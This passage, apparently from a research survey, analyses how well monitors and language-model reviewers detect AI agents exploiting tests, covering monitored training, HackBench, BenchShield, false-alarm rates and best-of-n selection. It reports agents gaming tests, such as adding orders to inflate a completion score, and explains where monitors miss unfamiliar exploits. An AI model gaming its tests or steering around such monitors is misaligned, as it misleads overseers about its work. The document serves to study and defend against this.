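| Outcome | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, did not trigger the monitor | 40.22 | 60.53 |
| Passed the tests, triggered the monitor | 28.57 | 0.56 |
| Passed the tests, total | 68.79 | 61.09 |
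| Triggered the monitor, passed or failed | 37.76 | 1.31 |

The monitored model lost nearly all the passes that depended on known shortcuts, a drop of 28 points. Clean passes rose by about 20 points, so the total pass rate fell by 7.7 points.

Clean passes rose because more runs avoided the shortcuts. Among runs that did not trigger the monitor, about 65% passed without monitored training and 61% passed with it, so these figures do not show that the model became better at fixing software. The comparison is imperfect because the unmonitored model may have used shortcuts mostly on harder tasks, which would leave easier ones among its clean runs.

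The same monitor both penalized exploits in training and measured how often they occurred. A shortcut missing from its list would go unpenalized and be counted as clean, while a legitimate run that happened to match a pattern would be counted as an exploit. The fall from 28.57% to 0.56% therefore shows that the model learned to avoid what the monitor detects. Measuring any remaining shortcuts would require a separate review by people or by a monitor not used in training.

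The experiment also did not test search at run time. If developers had used the monitor only to discard runs from the model trained without it, they would have removed the passes that depended on known shortcuts, but the rate of clean passes would have stayed at 40.22% unless the agent tried again.

### Reading the record without other evidence

Zheng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the task description, the agent's record and the final score for a sample of 40 runs, and asked whether each run contained an exploit. Its accuracy averaged 36.4% over three trials. By majority vote, it flagged 35% of the runs with exploits and 62.5% of the honest ones. Discarding the flagged runs would therefore have increased the share of runs with exploits, for example from 50% to 63%.

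They conclude that the record alone does not contain enough information. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a reviewer with no useful information would flag exploiting and honest runs equally often. The model flagged honest runs more often, which suggests that the sample contained many misleading cases or that the model and the human annotators applied different standards. For example, the annotators counted some failed attempts as exploits, which a model might not do.

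The BenchShield system adds evidence from the infrastructure that runs the evaluation, such as which files the agent could reach, what the grader received and where the score came from. Several language-model reviewers each examine one part of this evidence. In 144 test runs, the system reached a verdict on 126, and 121 of those verdicts (96%) were correct. It caught 50 of the 60 runs with exploits, missed two and left eight undecided. It wrongly flagged three of the 84 runs without exploits and left ten undecided.

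The gap between 36% and 96% probably overstates the value of the extra evidence, because the two tests used different runs. The 144 runs were controlled, with exploit runs replaying known exploits and honest runs following a reference solution or guidance based on it. BenchShield could also leave runs undecided, and its accuracy is 84% if those count as errors.

### One exploit command among 264

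Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested whether models can find the exact commands that make up an exploit. Their benchmark, HackBench, contains 169 runs by agents doing machine-learning research. The median run has 264 commands and about a million characters, but only one command belongs to an exploit. In 128 of the runs, the researchers used a language model to insert an exploit into the record of an honest run and adjust the later outputs to match. In the other 41, the agents carried out the exploits themselves.

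Claude Opus 5 did best. On average, it found 73% of a run's exploit commands, and 70% of the commands it flagged were exploits. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 65, while the other seven models scored between 32 and 61. Finding the exact command is harder than flagging a run, so these scores are not comparable with the accuracies above. Every run in HackBench contains an exploit, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a model would wrongly flag a clean run.

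The results for naturally occurring exploits may be too favorable. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to screen the records for candidates, so the benchmark lacks any exploits that this model missed.

### Why the same model does well in one test and badly in another

Claude Opus 5 ranked first on HackBench but did worse than guessing on the sample from Zheng and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was 93% accurate on the test in *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), which combined several public data sets, but caught only 9 of 14 exploit attempts in Kezendirane's study. The reviewer's capability therefore explains only part of the variation in these results.

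The length and type of the record also matter. Quan and colleagues left out records longer than 32,000 tokens, whereas a typical HackBench run has about 265,000, assuming four characters per token. Even within their limit, the four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 points less accurate on two data sets of long tool-use runs than on the others. Most of the drop came from missed exploits; the share the models caught fell by 25 to 28 points. These data sets also differ from the others in their tasks and labels, so length may not be the only cause.

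More capable monitors do perform better when the inputs are the same. Kezendirane gave several monitors identical records from an agent that processed orders. With one prompt, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model caught 13 of 14 exploit attempts but also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures. With another prompt, Llama caught only four exploit attempts and flagged no honest failures, while Gemini caught nine and flagged one honest failure. Gemini was also much better at the task itself, completing it in 9 of 10 attempts compared with Llama's 2 of 10.

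Extra evidence sometimes made the monitors worse. When Kezendirane added a summary of what each action had changed, Llama's false alarms on honest failures rose from 10 to 20 with the first prompt, and Gemini caught 9 exploit attempts instead of 11 with the second prompt.

Both models had trouble with an exploit that their prompts did not name, in which the agent added orders to its list to raise the percentage completed. Gemini flagged none of 25 such runs, although it usually described the extra work correctly. Llama flagged all 25 and none of 25 similar honest runs, but it wrongly explained every case as the agent removing orders. A simple two-rule check caught all 14 attempts at known exploits, with one false alarm among the 35 honest failures, but it missed every run with the unfamiliar exploit. A pattern list like the Qwen Team's probably also catches known exploits and misses new ones,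 so it needs regular updates.

### False alarms when exploits are rare

The share of runs with exploits also affects how accurate a reviewer appears. A reviewer that catches 65% of exploits and clears 97% of honest runs is 81% accurate if half of the runs contain exploits. If only 1% do, it is 97% accurate, but a reviewer that never flags anything would be 99% accurate.

In the study by Quan and colleagues, the two best reviewers with complete results wrongly flagged 2.2% and 3.5% of honest cases. Suppose a reviewer flags 3% of honest runs and catches 90% of runs with exploits. The table shows its results on 1,000 runs.

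| Runs with exploits | Caught | Missed | Honest runs flagged | Share of flagged runs with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 15 | 97% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 27 | 77% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 30 | 23% |

When only 1% of runs contain exploits, more than three quarters of the alarms are false. How much this matters depends on how the alarms are used. A developer who discards flagged runs loses 3% of the honest ones, but losing a run that failed its tests does no harm. A person who investigates every alarm spends most of the time on honest runs. In training, false alarms penalize honest work even when the run failed. In each case, reviewing a run once raises fewer false alarms than checking it at every step with the same error rate per check.

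### Choosing the best-reviewed run

A reviewer can also rank finished runs, much as a PRM can rank finished solutions. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter reviewer called Scout rated several runs per task, and the researchers kept the highest-rated one. The success rate was 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and 78.0% on SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 81.8% and 75.6% for single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. Both benchmarks count a run as successful if it passes their tests, so the results do not show whether Scout gave higher ratings to runs that didn't exploit those tests.

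Using a reviewer to rank runs makes it another verifier that selection can exploit. Suppose 2% of runs contain an exploit that the reviewer does not recognize, and that these runs always get the highest rating. An agent that makes one run submits such an exploit 2% of the time. Choosing the best-reviewed of eight runs raises this to 15%, and choosing from 32 raises it to 48%.

Discarding flagged runs and picking at random from the rest adds much less pressure. The share of unrecognized exploits stays near 2% however many runs the agent makes. But the pressure returns if the agent keeps trying until a run passes both the tests and the review, especially on hard tasks. Suppose the reviewer again catches 90% of exploits and flags 3% of honest runs. If an agent passes the tests honestly in 40% of its runs and through an exploit in 30%, about 7% of accepted runs contain exploits. On a harder task,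 where the agent passes honestly in 1% of its runs and through an exploit in 50%, about 84% of accepted runs contain exploits.

*SkillTV-Bench* (2026) used stored runs from 14 tasks to measure how the number of runs affects success. Single runs succeeded 22.9% of the time. With two of the selection methods, success peaked at five runs and then declined. With GPT-5.2 as the reviewer, success at ten runs was slightly below the single-run rate. Fourteen tasks are too few to distinguish a small decline from chance, but the results show that extra runs do not help if the reviewer cannot tell good runs from failures that look plausible.

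### Reading costs and discarded runs

Reviewing eight runs of typical HackBench length means reading about 2.1 million tokens. BenchShield's full review costs $5 to $10 per run, or $40 to $80 for eight. Its structural checks need no language model and take less than two minutes per run.

Reviewing only the runs that pass the tests requires fewer reviews. For the agent that passes honestly in 40% of runs and through exploits in 30%, each accepted result takes an average of 2.4 runs and 1.7 reviews. Without review, each would take 1.4 runs, but 43% of accepted results would contain exploits, compared with 7% with review.

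Another way to save money is to have a cheap model pick out suspicious excerpts for a stronger one to judge. Quan and colleagues tested this using AUROC, the probability that a random case with an exploit gets a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. AUROC was 0.977 when Qwen 3.5 Flash read the whole record, 0.958 when it judged excerpts it had picked itself, and 0.879 when the weaker GPT-5 Nano picked them. GPT-5 Nano probably left out evidence that Qwen would have used.

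Strict review also discards useful runs. In a separate experiment in *The Verification Horizon*, an agent rated finished software projects by inspecting the code rather than the record of how a model wrote it. About 9,100 of the 19,050 projects scored at least 8 out of 10. A smaller model trained on only those projects scored 23.5 on a coding benchmark, compared with 21.6 after training on a random sample of the same size. With longer training on all 19,050 projects, it scored 24.8, so the discarded half still contained useful examples.
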